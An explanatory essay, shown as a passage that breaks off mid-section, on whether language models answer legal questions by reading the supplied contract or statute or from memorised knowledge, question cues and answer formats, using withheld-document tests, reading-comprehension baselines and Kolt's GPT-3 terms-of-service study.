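# Can language models answer legal questions without reading the document?

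## Where an answer about a legal document can come from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now use them to ask about leases, website terms, statutes and court judgments. The user pastes in the text, or a search system finds passages from it and adds them to the model's prompt (engineers call this retrieval). The model then replies, usually in fluent, confident prose.

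A language model can answer a legal question correctly without using the source document, meaning the contract, statute or judgment that should settle the question. The same document, or thousands of similar ones, may have been in the model's training data, or the wording of the question may have revealed the answer. The reply looks the same in each case, so researchers have built tests that hide the document, change it, or reword the question.

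A model can be said to have read a contract, for the purposes of one question, if its answer depends on the contract in the right way. The answer should change if the clause that settles the question changes, but not if an irrelevant clause does. This definition concerns only behaviour, so these tests don't need to settle whether language models understand anything, which computer scientists and linguists dispute. Noam Kolt's article *Predicting Consumer Contracts* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2022), which tested OpenAI's model GPT-3 on website terms, similarly sets aside the dispute about understanding and examines only the model's outputs.

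### From prompt to answer

A good language model will predict "school" after the words "she took the LSAT and applied to law", an example from Kolt. The simplest method Kolt gives for making such predictions is to search millions of web pages for a phrase, such as "many legal questions concerning contracts are", and count how often the next word is "difficult". This method fails when the phrase is new, because there is nothing to count. Perhaps nobody has ever written the same sentence about ancient Roman commercial contracts, for example.

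Modern models use neural networks, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give words of similar meaning similar lists. What a model learns from sentences about a "contract" then carries over to sentences about an "agreement". This matters for legal questions because a model can make predictions about a contract it has never been given.

Those expectations come from pretraining. The developer runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network (175 billion of them in GPT-3), so that its predictions improve. Developers usually train the model further, for instance to follow instructions, but the parameters stay fixed in ordinary use. When someone asks a question, the model takes in the whole prompt (instructions, document, question) and uses its parameters to compute a probability for every possible next word. The answer therefore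 depends on both the document and the training, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

In Kolt's illustration, the model answers a yes/no question by giving "yes" a probability of 43 percent, "no" 29 percent, and other words the rest, and it outputs "yes". If only the two permitted answers count, the probability of "yes" is 43/72, or about 60 percent. Current models often write out some reasoning before they answer. They also predict each word of that reasoning from the prompt and their parameters, so the reasoning can draw on the same mixture of the two.

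Two expressions keep the ingredients apart:

P(answer | question)

P(answer | question, document)

The vertical bar means "given". The upper expression is the probability the model assigns to an answer given only the question, and the lower one is the probability given both the question and the document. Suppose a customer asks whether a small online shop must tell customers every time it changes its terms, and the shop's terms were not in the training data. From the question alone, the model might give "yes" a probability of 6 percent. The customer then pastes in the terms, which plainly say that the shop will notify customers, and this raises the probability of "yes" by 92 points, to 98 percent.

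If the terms had contained no such promise, the probability of "yes" might have fallen from 6 percent without the document to 1 percent with it. The model would have answered "no" either way, and the two probabilities would hardly differ, even though the document had the effect it should.

### The sources of a correct answer

One of Kolt's questions is whether Microsoft commits to telling users about every change to its terms. A model could arrive at the right answer in several ways.

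An answer about a legal document should come from the document itself. Suppose a user asks whether Microsoft will tell them when it changes its services agreement. In section 7a of the version that took effect on 30 September 2025, Microsoft (2025) reserves the right to change the terms at any time and adds "we'll tell you when we do", so the answer under that version is yes. A user who asked whether Microsoft will itemise every change should get a different reply, because the agreement's introduction offers a summary of only "the most notable changes". The model also has to rely on the right clause. In section 9j, Microsoft promises customers with recurring purchases at least 15 days' notice of price changes. A model that answered "yes" to the first question because of section 9j would be right only by luck, since that section deals only with prices.

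The question can also contain an informational cue, which is anything apart from the source document that makes one answer more likely. Kolt's published sample includes examples, though they were not written to illustrate cues. One question asks whether Google will "always" let users transfer their content out of their accounts, and the answer is no. Another asks whether Amazon "sometimes" gives a refund for an item that the customer has not returned, and the answer is yes. People who take multiple-choice exams learn to distrust "always" and trust "sometimes". In the Microsoft question, "every time" makes "no" seem more likely, but that answer is wrong. The company's name is another kind of cue, because it can lead the model to use what it has learned about that company. GPT-3 tended to do better on questions that named the company.

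A model's prior knowledge is what it learned in training. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, a sceptical article on language models in legal practice, calls the information a model has memorised in its parameters "parametric knowledge". This may include the text of the document in question. Kolt thinks GPT-3's training data probably included many companies' website terms, because those terms are public and most of the data came from web pages. OpenAI has not released the data, so nobody outside the company can check. A model that had memorised section 7a could answer the Microsoft question correctly without being given the document.

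Memorised text goes out of date, however. Microsoft's (2026) summary of changes for the version effective 30 September 2026 lists no change to the notification clause, but it does say that new disputes go to JAMS instead of the American Arbitration Association, which the previous version named. A model working from its memory of the 2025 text would send a customer to the wrong arbitration provider.

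Memory also makes test scores harder to interpret, because a model's training data may contain the test's questions, answers or source documents. This is called contamination. Kolt wrote 200 new questions so that GPT-3 could not have seen them. *LegalBench* (Guha et al., 2023), a public collection of legal tests for language models, then republished all 200 with a reworded version of each. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, lists the set of 400 question–answer pairs among its publicly available data. A model trained after 2023 may therefore have seen both the questions and the answers, so a high score from it is weaker evidence than the same score from GPT-3.

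Prior knowledge also includes expectations about what a type of document usually says. These can be very informative for consumer contracts, which closely resemble one another. Boyack (2025), in *Abuse of Contract*, examined the online terms of 100 companies in six sectors and found that the overwhelming majority took away consumers' ordinary legal rights in several ways at once, with little variety between companies. Becher and Benoliel (2021), in *Sneak in Contracts*, studied 500 contracts that users of popular American websites accept when they sign up. According to Hila Keren's review in the online journal Jotwell, 479 of them let the firm change the terms, and only 5 to 6 percent of those 479 included a promise to tell consumers that a change had occurred.

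A standard term is a clause that matches what documents of its kind normally provide, and an unusual term is one that departs from it. Microsoft's promise in section 7a is unusual, so a model that relied on what website contracts normally provide would wrongly answer "no".

Expectations can also conflict. Keren explains that traditional contract law does not let one party change a contract alone. A model that relied on this rule, rather than on what companies put in their terms, might expect some duty to consult the customer and answer "yes". That answer would be correct for Microsoft, even though the model did not get it from reading Microsoft's terms.

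The last source is the answer format. Random guessing gets, on average, half of yes/no questions and a quarter of four-option questions right. Guessing is easier still when one answer is more common than the others. In Kolt's test set, the correct answer was "no" for 55 percent of the questions, so a program that always output "no" would score 55 percent, which researchers call the majority-class baseline. Open-ended questions remove most of this advantage, but they are harder to grade, which is why Kolt and many others accept the yes/no format.

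*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) had people and models predict missing contract terms. It gives a comparable list of sources for anyone who has to supply such a term: the text of the deal, the pattern of other deals, the law's defaults, and the decision-maker's own sense of what the outcome should be. The list doesn't include cues and answer formats, which come in when someone turns a legal problem into a test question.

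A shortcut is a way of reaching the expected answer without doing what the question was meant to test, which here is consulting the document. Any source other than the document can provide one.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports that a model "didn't read the contract" can mean at least three things. The model may be able to answer without the document. It may ignore a document it has been given. Or the document may influence the answer without always overriding the model's prior expectations.

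To illustrate the difference with the online shop example, the table shows the probability of "yes" for three imaginary models, first from the question alone and then with each of two versions of the shop's terms.

| Imaginary model | Question only | Terms with a plain promise to notify | Terms with no such promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the document | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Weighs it against expectations | 6% | 39% | 3% |
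| Follows the document | 6% | 98% | 1% |

All three models have the same figure in the question-only column. If most shops make no promise to notify, all three will also do well when a researcher withholds the terms and asks about many shops. A score clearly above what a model could get from the answer format alone supports the claim that it can answer without the document, but doesn't show whether it uses the document when it has it.

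To support the claim that a model ignores the document, a researcher has to change the document so that the correct answer changes, and then find that the model's output does not change. For the model that uses the document, the probability of "yes" moves from 3 to 39 percent between the two versions of the terms, but the most probable answer is "no" both times. A researcher who recorded only the yes/no answers would miss this change and wrongly conclude that the text had no effect. Where a provider does not disclose the probabilities, the researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times, with the model's random variation switched on, and counting the answers.

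The figures for weighing an expectation against the contract's wording come from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for combining an expectation with new evidence. A 6 percent chance of "yes" is odds of 6 to 94, or about 0.064. The rule multiplies these odds by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times likelier this wording would be in a contract that requires the shop to notify than in one that does not. If the model treats the wording as 10 times likelier, the odds rise to 0.64, a probability of 39 percent, while 1,000 times likelier raises them to 64, or 98 percent. Nobody programs a language model to do this calculation, but it shows how a strong expectation can outweigh a clause that contradicts it.

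It is sometimes reasonable to weigh the text against what similar clauses usually mean. Suppose the shop's terms state only that it "will post changes on this page", leaving unclear whether posting counts as telling customers. A good lawyer would consider what such clauses usually mean, and might reasonably conclude that it does not. The model is at fault if it gives a plain promise no more weight than a vague one. Evidence of this fault would be answers that follow the text but are less accurate for unusual terms than for equally clear standard ones.

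### Typical and unusual documents

In Becher and Benoliel's sample, 479 contracts let the firm change the terms, and 24 to 29 of those firms promise to tell consumers when they do. If asked whether each firm makes this promise, a model that always answered "no" would be right about 450 times, or roughly 94 percent of the time, without seeing any of the contracts. The score alone would not distinguish it from a careful reader who made a few mistakes. But a careful reader's mistakes would probably be scattered, while this model would give the wrong answer to every customer who had a right to notice.

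Such a model probably does worse on real questions than on questions about randomly chosen contracts. People often ask about a clause because something in their contract looks odd, or because they negotiated a departure from the usual form. Where the usual form takes rights away from consumers, as in most of the terms Boyack examined, a departure will often favour the customer, so a model that assumes the usual form will tend to err in the company's favour. A Microsoft user who was confidently told "no" would have little reason to look for section 7a.

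## Withholding the text and comparing scores

A model that answered "no" to every question about the contracts in Becher and Benoliel's sample could score about as well as a careful reader. Withholding the contracts and asking the same questions again shows how well a model scores without reading them. Computer scientists used this test with news stories and children's books well before ChatGPT. Kolt later used it with GPT-3 and website terms, and Arbel and Hoffman used it with models from 2026.

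This withheld-document test produces two scores. The full score is the share of questions a model answers correctly with the source document in its prompt, and the question-only score is the share it answers correctly without it. The test takes little work to run, but its result is easy to overinterpret.

### Running the test

To avoid contamination, the researcher ideally starts by writing new questions. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, built one of their two test sets from American bar exam questions. Some of these were already in a public collection that developers may have used for training. They therefore reported separate results for questions from a commercial workbook, which to their knowledge nobody had released as a dataset. Even when the questions are new, the model may remember an old public document, so the researcher also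 needs new or private documents to rule that out.

The two runs should use the same prompt except for the document. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, also keeps the model, its settings and the scoring rules fixed, so that only the supplied evidence varies.

The instructions in the prompt matter a great deal when a model has no document. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which compares how AI agents and people search document collections, prompted six leading models to guess even when unsure. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory over long texts, prompted models to abstain unless they could answer with confidence.

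Suppose a model faces 100 yes/no questions without the documents, declines 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. If refusals count as errors, it scores 45, below the 50 expected from guessing. If each refusal earns half a point, as a guess would on average, it scores 65. Giving half points makes more sense for measuring how much a model could answer without reading. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) likewise gave invalid answers a quarter of a point on four-option questions.

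The researcher then asks every question with and without the document and records each result, because the totals alone don't show which answers changed. The researcher should also compare both scores with chance and with the majority-class baseline.

### An example with 100 leases

Suppose a researcher writes 100 yes/no questions, each about a different new lease, and makes "yes" correct for half of them. A model answers all 100 with the lease and again without it. These invented results sort the questions by how each run went:

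| | Right without the lease | Wrong without the lease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the lease | 58 | 24 | 82 |
| Wrong with the lease | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The full score is 58 + 24 = 82 percent, and the question-only score is 58 + 6 = 64 percent. Two simple formulas compare them:

gain from the document = full score − question-only score = 82 − 64 = 18 points

above-chance share = (question-only score − chance) / (full score − chance) = (64 − 50) / (82 − 50) = 14/32, or about 44 percent

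Random guessing would have scored 50. The model scores 32 points above chance with the lease and 14 points above it without, so its share of the above-chance score without the lease is 44 percent. If "no" had been correct for 55 of the questions, 55 would be a fairer baseline than chance, and the share would drop to 9/27, or 33 percent. The share is unreliable when the full score is close to chance. For example, scores of 52 with the leases and 51 without them would give a meaningless share of 50 percent.

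Could the 18-point gain be luck? McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results like these, ignores the 70 questions on which both runs were right or both were wrong. It looks at the 30 on which they differed. If the lease made no difference to the model's accuracy, each of those 30 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, so a split near 15 to 15 would be normal. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

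(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324/30 = 10.8

Luck alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 10.8 or more about one time in a thousand. With counts this small, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which gives a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 about once in 700 tries. Luck is a poor explanation under either calculation. Both calculations treat the questions as independent, so the example has one question per lease. Ten questions about the same lease might all go wrong together because of one misread definition.

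Providing a document can make some answers worse, as with the six questions that the model got right only without the lease. With the lease, the model may have misread a clause or found a similar one that dealt with something else. Its correct answers without the lease may also have been lucky guesses.

The 58 questions that the model answered correctly both times are harder to interpret, because the table doesn't show whether the second answer came from prior knowledge or from the lease. A model could produce this table by consulting every lease, finding the right clause in most of them, and happening to repeat an earlier correct guess 58 times. A model that kept its first answer in 70 cases and used the lease in only 30 could produce the same table. The number of correct answers that came from the leases could therefore be anywhere between roughly 24 and 82. Even the 24 is approximate,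 since a model whose answers vary randomly will occasionally switch from wrong to right by chance.

The model's probabilities can help with some of the 58, since they may change even when the answer doesn't. But if the probability of the correct answer is 98 percent both with and without the lease, the researcher can't tell whether the model used the lease, because the probability could have risen by at most two percentage points.

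### What the test found in reading comprehension

In the reading-comprehension research of the 2010s, a model received a passage and a question and had to produce the answer. Researchers trained small neural networks from scratch on thousands of examples from the same dataset they used for testing. Dozens of teams competed for the top score, but many of the papers never reported how well a model could do without the passage or without the question.

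In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) made two versions of each of five well-known datasets, one with only the passages intact and one with only the questions intact. Both versions kept the original format. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage and answer with a randomly chosen question. For the question-only version, they randomised the passages. Where the model had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the possible answers through random gibberish so that it could still do so. They then trained and tested the same kinds of model on the altered data.

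The bAbI dataset has 20 artificial tasks with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Passage-only models scored above 50 percent on 14 of the tasks. On task 20 they scored 100 percent, the same as models that also had the question. On task 18 a question-only model scored 91 percent, compared with 93 percent for a model that had both the question and the passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the other four datasets.

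| Dataset | Full | Question-only | Passage-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (CBT), names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| CBT, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CBT, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| CBT, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What (strict version) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (exact match) | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next sentence, choosing from ten candidates. Chance is 10 percent, so the above-chance share for names is (50.6 − 10) / (74.9 − 10), or 63 percent. For verbs it is 108 percent, because the model did better without the story. Grammar and common phrases are often enough to pick a verb or a preposition, and the extra text may have made training harder. The verb and preposition scores come from a weaker type of model than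 the name and noun scores. In another version of the experiment, a model that read only the last of the 20 sentences scored 22.8 percent on names, and one that read all 20 scored 22.6 percent.

Who-did-What asks the model to supply a person's name removed from a news article, using a second article about the same events. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that their models had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN dataset replaces names with anonymous labels to guard against this, and scores on it fell much further than on Who-did-What when either the question or the passage was missing. A question-only model still got 25.6 percent on CNN, whereas random guessing would get only about 4 percent, because a passage mentions 26 people, places or organisations on average.

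SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, depended most on the text. This was clearly due in large part to its format. The model has to answer with a stretch of text from the passage, which is very hard to do without seeing the passage. Similarly, a question about a lease will be harder to answer without the lease if it asks for the exact notice period, or for the sentence that sets it, than if it asks whether the tenant must give notice.

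But SQuAD was easy in a different way, because a system could answer some of its questions with the passage but without much understanding of it. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, looked for such questions in 12 datasets. One of their examples asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The passage contains only one date, November 2014, so a system can find the answer from the word "When" and ignore the rest of the question.

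They tested for this by giving their systems only the first few words of each question. On SQuAD, the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 77.2 with the whole question to 44.6 with four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. On QAngaroo, whose questions are database entries with a blank to fill, the score was 49.3 with the full question and 47.5 with only the first word.

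They also looked for word matching. For each question they found the sentence in the passage that shared the most words with it, and checked whether that sentence contained the answer. In SQuAD, it did for 76 percent of the questions. Their system scored 80.6 on those and 66.4 on the rest.

When Sugawara and colleagues set aside the questions that these tricks could solve, scores on the remaining "hard" questions were far lower, such as 45.2 on SQuAD. Some of that drop comes from the method, since they used the same systems to decide which questions were easy. On MCTest, a set of four-option questions about stories, their system got only 4.3 percent of the hard questions right, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. That can only happen if the selection removed the questions the system got right.

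The withheld-document test cannot detect word matching, because word matching needs the document. For example, a model might answer a question about when the rent is due by looking for any date in the lease. If the lease contains only one date, the model will fail without the lease and succeed with it, so the gain will look like good reading. The weakness will show only with a lease that gives one date for the rent and another for the deposit.

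### Removing the question as well

Large language models can find shortcuts in a test without being trained on its examples. Balepur and colleagues gave four open models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions, along with a few solved examples to show the format. The tests covered school science (ARC), academic subjects (MMLU) and the most likely continuation of everyday scenes (HellaSwag). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models beat the score from always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5 percent. People wrote the correct endings in HellaSwag and a computer program wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped the models identify the correct answers.

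Sometimes the options also reveal the question. If a test about leases offers "14 days", "30 days", "60 days" and "90 days", the question is probably about notice, and a model trained on many leases will favour one of them. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 had written a question that one of the options could answer and then chosen the correct option. In 42 percent of these, its guess had the same meaning as the original question.

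To check whether the models had memorised the tests, Balepur and colleagues restored the question and made the options useless, for example by leaving all four blank or by printing the correct answer four times. A model that remembered that the answer was "C" could still have given it. The scores hardly ever rose above the baseline, so the researchers found no evidence that memory alone explained the results.

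Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, reached a different conclusion, using three experiments to attribute high scores without the questions to contamination. They gave 17 open models only the answer options from six tests and found even higher scores. InternLM-2.5-7B, a Chinese model, scored 74.9 percent on HellaSwag without the questions and 89.2 percent with them.

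They first shuffled the options, and the average score on ARC barely changed, from 38.37 to 38.19 percent. They then kept each correct option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8 to 35.3 percent, which suggested that the model had recognised particular sets of options. Finally, they deliberately contaminated Llama 2 7B by training it on test questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only score rose from 30.8 to 63.1 percent in those subjects, but only from 27.7 to 36.5 percent in 15 others.

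The training experiment shows that contamination can produce high scores without the question. It doesn't show how contaminated the released models were, because Cao and colleagues could not inspect those models' training data. Replacing the wrong options also removes the hints a model could use to work out the missing question, so the fall in Qwen2's score fits Balepur's explanation as well.

Balepur's memory test would detect a model that remembered the letter of the correct answer, but not one that remembered only the wording. Cao's shuffling result suggests that memory of the wording is what to test for. The two studies also used mostly different models, so both explanations may be right in different cases.

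Newer models can do this too. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 of them, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC from the options alone. They also read 180 of the written explanations that three of the models gave for their choices. Some gave silly reasons, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83 percent of the time when its answer was right and 9 percent when its answer was wrong. A model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, and the researchers treat it only as soft evidence. They conclude that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw, since it can take skill.

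That is a fair point about tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it matters much less to a tenant who wants to know what a lease says. Even a clever inference about what the lease probably provides, made without reading it, will be wrong about the same unusual terms as a crude guess.

The answer options can contain clues to the answer, so a multiple-choice test of reading also needs a control that removes both the document and the question. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reports this control for five reading-comprehension tests, and models beat the majority-class baseline on all of them. Chance is therefore too low a baseline for such tests, and the options-only score is better.

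### Question-only scores on long documents

Some benchmarks for long documents report scores with the text removed. *LongBench* (2023) was an early example and recommended using the gain in score from supplying the text as an indicator of understanding. Its successor, *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), has 503 four-option questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. Thirty-three of them concern legal documents, but the paper doesn't report question-only scores for these separately. The table below shows results for five models from 2024. The last two columns use the formulas above, with chance at 25 percent.

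| Model | With document | Without | Gain | Above-chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1 | 33.1 | 17.0 | 32% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3 | 27.6 | 16.7 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4 | 30.0 | 9.4 | 35% |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2 | 26.2 | 4.0 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 | 25.8 | 4.2 | 16% |

Bai and colleagues describe most of the question-only scores as comparable to random guessing. GPT-4o scored higher, at 33.1 percent, but a program that always chose option C would score about 30 percent. With 503 questions, a difference of about three points could easily be due to chance.

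The average also hides differences between types of task. On questions about a single document, GPT-4o scored 48.6 percent with the text and 40.0 percent without it, so it kept 64 percent of its above-chance score. Bai and colleagues think the models had probably seen some of the documents and novels in training.

*OKBench* (2025), a system that generates new questions on demand, is at the other extreme. When models had to write their own answers, Gemma 3 27B got 17 percent right without the relevant passage and 90 percent with it. Llama 3.1 8B went from under 3 percent to 83 percent. The questions cover new facts, which models are unlikely to have memorized, and this format gives them no options to guess from.

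In *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark on epidemiology papers, scores without the paper depended on the type of question. On its factual questions, the average score fell from 0.78 with the paper to 0.12 without it. On another part of the benchmark, where the options reveal more about the answer, models averaged about 0.35 from the question and options alone.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* also tried to separate luck from memory. Random guessing on the yes/no and either/or questions would have correctly answered about 3 percent of the whole test. The models got more than half of these questions right without any documents, so they must have known something relevant or picked up hints from the wording.

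Zheng and colleagues used housing-law questions that are closer to what a tenant might ask. They took yes/no questions about eviction law in more than 50 American jurisdictions from a database that legal researchers had compiled. When a search system supplied passages from state statutes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 23.53 points, to 71.71 percent. That implies an accuracy of about 48 percent without the passages, no better than guessing, which looks like strong evidence that the model needed the statutes.

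Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing the statutes with text written by another model, GPT-3.5. Without being given any statutes, GPT-3.5 wrote out the legal issues and the rules that probably applied. With this text in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.51 percent, so GPT-3.5's general knowledge of housing law was enough to gain about 20 of the 23.5 points. The search system didn't always find the right statute, so the full text of the correct law might have helped more. Still, a question-only score from a single bare prompt can badly underestimate what models could do without the document.

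Some benchmark designers use the withheld-document test to remove questions. For *RECON*, three models tried all 1,604 candidate questions without the documents, and a question failed the check if at least two of them answered it correctly. This makes the benchmark a harder test of reading, but it makes the question-only score on the remaining questions unreliable. The same three models will do badly without the documents on the final set of 1,414 questions, because the designers chose the questions that way. *RECON* acknowledges this and calls the resulting score a "downward-biased floor".

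Filtering legal questions also leaves a test with a higher share of unusual terms than real contracts have, because the questions that models can answer without the contract are mostly about standard terms. The filtered test is good for checking whether a model uses the contract, but it is a poor guide to how often the model is right in ordinary use.

### What high and low scores leave open

A high question-only score shows that the answers are predictable, not that a model ignores the document when it has one. A lawyer who has handled hundreds of leases could probably answer 64 of the 100 lease questions without reading the lease, but would still read it if it were available. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), summarizing earlier research, says that success with part of the input "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs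 with Counterfactuals* (2023) raises the same doubt about models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier can often do this from the second sentence alone, but testing whether a model given both sentences relies only on the second requires a different experiment.

Even a gain of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the text. If 15 answers to the lease questions had changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, the two scores would have been identical, even though the leases had changed 30 answers. Something similar may have happened in *EpiQAL*, where two models did no better with the full paper than without it on one part of the test. *EpiQAL* suggests that, rather than ignoring the long text, the models were led by it to tick too many options, which lowered their scores under the strict scoring.

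A small gain can also mean that the model failed to find the right clause in a long document. Xia's remedy is a further run in which the model gets only the passages that settle the question. In the lease example, suppose the model scores 90 percent when it has just the relevant clause. The most that the lease could add is then 90 − 64 = 26 points, and with the whole lease the model gained 18:

(full score − question-only score) / (clause-only score − question-only score) = 18/26, or about 69 percent

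The model recovered roughly two thirds of the available benefit and lost the rest because of the lease's length. Xia tested five open models this way. With artificial documents, the models recovered less of the benefit when the evidence was inside a long text than when they received it alone.

The formula does not work if the clause brings no improvement, and Xia marks such cases as invalid. The result can also exceed 100 percent, because the selected passage may leave out something useful. This is a risk with contracts, where a clause about "the Premises" may depend on a definition 20 pages earlier.

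A low question-only score doesn't guarantee that a model reads the document. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together revealed the answer, but neither did alone. A model that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both could score 100 percent without understanding either.

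They then looked for patterns of this kind in the original SNLI data. A model that saw only the second sentence got 70.1 percent right. When they added only the last noun of the first sentence, the score rose to 74.6 percent, as the model solved 15 percent of the pairs it had missed. In one of these pairs, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly labeled the pair a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

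A model can score higher with the document than without it and still not use the clause that answers the question. Suppose a test uses leases from two landlords. One landlord's form allows pets and forbids subletting, and the other's does the reverse. Without the leases, yes and no are equally likely answers to "May the tenant keep a dog?" and "May the tenant sublet?", so the question-only score will be 50 percent. With the leases, a model that has learned the two forms can recognise the landlord's name and answer every question correctly without using either clause. Its gain from the document will be 50 points, the largest possible on this test. To detect this, the researcher would have to change the pet clause in one of the leases and keep the landlord's name the same.

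## The GPT-3 study of questions about terms of service

Most people who use Google, Amazon or Netflix have accepted their terms of service without reading them. In an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Noam Kolt tested whether GPT-3 could read such contracts for them, and compared its answers with and without the text. GPT-3 answered 77 percent of the questions correctly with the text and 60.5 percent without it. The higher score with the text is solid evidence that the text helped, but the 60.5 percent score is weaker evidence than it looks that GPT-3 could answer the questions without it.

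### How the test worked

Kolt started from a ranking of the 20 most-visited websites in the United States in November 2020. Two of the sites had the same terms as a third, so Kolt replaced them with Instagram and ESPN. Kolt, an attorney, then wrote ten yes/no questions about each site's terms, covering matters such as eligibility, payment, liability, copyright and disputes. One question asks whether a customer can sue Zoom in a small claims court (yes). Another asks whether all Netflix subscribers have the same billing cycle (no). The terms contain an answer to every question.

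GPT-3 never received a whole contract, because it could process only 2,048 tokens at once (a token is about four characters of English). For each question, Kolt supplied an excerpt of 100 to 1,350 words, averaging about 450, that included the relevant passage. This made the task easier than finding one clause in a long document, so the 77 percent is more comparable to the clause-only score in Xia's experiments than to a score on full contracts.

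The prompt began by describing GPT-3 as "a highly intelligent legal question answering bot". It then gave the company's name, the title of the document and the excerpt, and ended with the question. Kolt asked each question once, in a separate prompt, with the temperature at zero. Temperature controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, and at zero the model gives its most probable answer. On four questions GPT-3 replied with the company's name, so Kolt used whichever of "yes" and "no" was more probable.

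Kolt also rewrote all 200 questions in language that is harder to read, and ran them with and without the excerpts.

| | With the excerpt | Without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original wording | 77.0% | 60.5% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-3, harder wording | 68.5% | 54.5% | 14.0 points |
| Always answering "no" | 55.0% | 55.0% | none |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |

### How much GPT-3 could answer without the contract

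A program that always answered "no" would get 110 of the 200 questions right. Without the excerpts, GPT-3 got 121. To judge whether 11 extra answers mean much, treat the 200 questions as a sample of all the questions that an attorney might have written about such terms. A method that is right 55 percent of the time overall will score a little more on some samples and a little less on others. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

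standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

GPT-3 was 5.5 points ahead of the majority-class baseline, or about 1.6 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they rule out luck. A method with a true accuracy of 55 percent would get 121 or more questions right about one time in 15. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the questions come in groups of ten, each about a single contract.

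The result looks stronger when compared with random guessing. GPT-3's 121 correct answers are 21 more than the expected 100, or about three standard errors, though a preference for "no" could account for up to ten of those 21. Its results on the harder wordings also suggest that GPT-3 didn't know much about the terms. Without the excerpts, it got 109 of those right, one fewer than it would have by always answering "no". Its question-only score over both versions was 57.5 percent.

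The benefit from the excerpts is much clearer. Kolt reports totals, not which answers changed, but the totals are enough for a cautious version of McNemar's test. GPT-3 got 46 questions wrong with the excerpt, so at most 46 answers can have gone from right to wrong when Kolt supplied it. In that extreme case, 79 went from wrong to right:

(79 − 46)² / (79 + 46) = 1,089/125 = 8.7

Any other split that fits the totals gives a higher value. If the questions were independent, a value of 8.7 or more would occur by chance about one time in 300.

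The above-chance share, measured from the majority-class baseline, is (60.5 − 55) / (77 − 55), or 25 percent. The margin is so uncertain that the true share could be anywhere from zero to a little over half.

Some of the gain may have come from the company's name rather than the excerpt. The prompt with the excerpt also named the company, and the article prints no separate prompt for the runs without the excerpt. If Kolt removed both, some questions no longer identified the company they were about. One question, which *LegalBench* reprints, asks whether other users can still see content 30 days after someone has asked to delete it. The excerpt comes from Instagram's terms, but the question doesn't mention Instagram, so even a model that had memorised those terms word for word could not have known that they were the relevant ones. If the name was missing, part of the 16.5 points would have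 come from learning which company the question was about, and the question-only score would understate what GPT-3 remembered.

### Questions that name the company

Kolt used a regression, which estimates how the outcome varies with one characteristic while holding the others constant, to find out which kinds of question GPT-3 handled best. Holding the others constant matters because questions that name the company might, for example, also come with shorter excerpts.

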